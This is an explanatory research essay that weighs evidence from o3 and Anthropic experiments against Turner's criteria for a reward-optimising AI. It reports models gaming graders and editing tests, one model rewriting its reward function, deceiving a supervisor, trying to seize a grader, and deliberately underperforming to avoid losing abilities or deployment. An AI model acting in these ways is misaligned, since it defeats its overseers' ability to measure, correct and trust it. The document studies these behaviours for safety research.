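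The model's awareness of grading was low in real coding sessions inside Anthropic. But when the researchers made training prompts look more like real use, the same habits declined substantially while awareness fell only modestly, so something else must also have contributed to the habits. Anthropic did not test whether strengthening the model's awareness of grading would make it cheat more.

These results add to those from o3. The document method shows that a model's beliefs about a grader can change what it does, and the suppression experiment links similar thoughts to behaviour that training had rewarded. Both results fit the definition of reward-seeking, within limits, but neither shows how much the model values the reward.

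### Turner's criteria for a reward optimiser

Turner's forecast is about literal reward maximisation, which is a stronger claim. He predicts that ordinary RL won't spontaneously produce a system that does this, which he calls a reward optimiser. To refute the prediction, a published result would have to show an RL-trained system that meets three conditions.

The system must choose reward over finishing the task more than 70 percent of the time, across a wide range of tasks. The late o3 checkpoint's figure of 87 percent doesn't count, because breaking the promise also finished the task. The opposite condition comes closer, because the model kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, even though it needed the tool to finish. But it could have done so out of honesty, especially after reading documents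 about honesty, and the early checkpoint also kept its promise 76 percent of the time. In the number task, following the hint meant ignoring the request for the sake of reward, but that is only one artificial task. Across the wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader at most 42 percent of the time.

The behaviour must also come from standard RL, not from instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The o3 run meets this condition best, since OpenAI carried it out to improve the model's abilities. The documents in the later experiment changed the model's beliefs about what graders want, but contained no instructions to care about it. Denison and colleagues' model is a poorer candidate because they designed its training to reward cheating.

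Finally, the system must try to influence the reward itself, for example by rewriting the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Using the quotation marks a grader prefers doesn't do this, and in the promise test the model deceived a supervisor, not the grader. Redwood's models come closer because they edited the tests that determined their reward, but nobody offered them a choice between earning reward and finishing a task that would earn none. Denison and colleagues' model did rewrite its reward function, but in only 0.14 percent of trials. Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic knowingly trained in hackable environments, tried to take over a grader in one simulation, which doesn't establish a reliable preference.

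No result described here meets all three conditions, so Turner's prediction stands for now. He also predicts that such a system won't arise from RL alone, without imitating stories about AI. To refute this, researchers would need a reward optimiser that meets the same three conditions and one more. They could find it in a model that had never read about AI, show that it persists after they remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or credibly trace its behaviour to RL alone. The o3 and Claude experiments don't test this second prediction, because the models had read about AI before RL began.

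### Reward for itself or as a means

None of these experiments determines whether a model that seeks reward values it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both. A model that likes high scores and a model that wants them to avoid being retrained would respond to the documents the same way. If the grader could no longer affect whether they were retrained, only the second would lose its reason to seek high scores.

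In a discussion of the number task, one commenter argued that the late o3 checkpoint probably sought reward only within the current episode. A model with long-term plans would be foolish to reveal its misconduct in such an obvious test, since developers could then train it away. One of the researchers replied that the model had little reason to hide anything, because it hadn't yet had safety training and could reasonably expect that a trick in a toy task wouldn't lead to expensive retraining. A model with a hidden long-term goal might also pick up a habit of seeking reward because the habit works, without thinking about the goal each time.

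The transcripts give mixed evidence on whether the model pursued reward itself. In the survey test, the late checkpoint wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which suggests that it cared about nothing beyond the episode. In another test, the model learned that if it did well, developers would remove some of its abilities and not deploy it. Deliberate underperformance and similar misconduct in this test rose from 1.7 percent at the end of capabilities training to 10.8 percent in the released o3. OpenAI judged that this behaviour was at least partly motivated by concern about deployment or lost abilities. A model that wanted only a high score would normally have answered correctly, unless it thought the test rewarded doing badly.

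Asking the model whether it wants reward doesn't help much, because such questions lead it to speculate at length about what the questioner wants to hear. A version of the document method might work better. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that high scores protect a model from being changed and another that high scores lead to changes, then see whether both still pursue the score. If only the first did, reward would look like a way to avoid being changed rather than a goal in itself. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports no such test. In the discussion there, the researcher called for better ways to tell these motives apart and for safeguards that developers could use when they can't tell.
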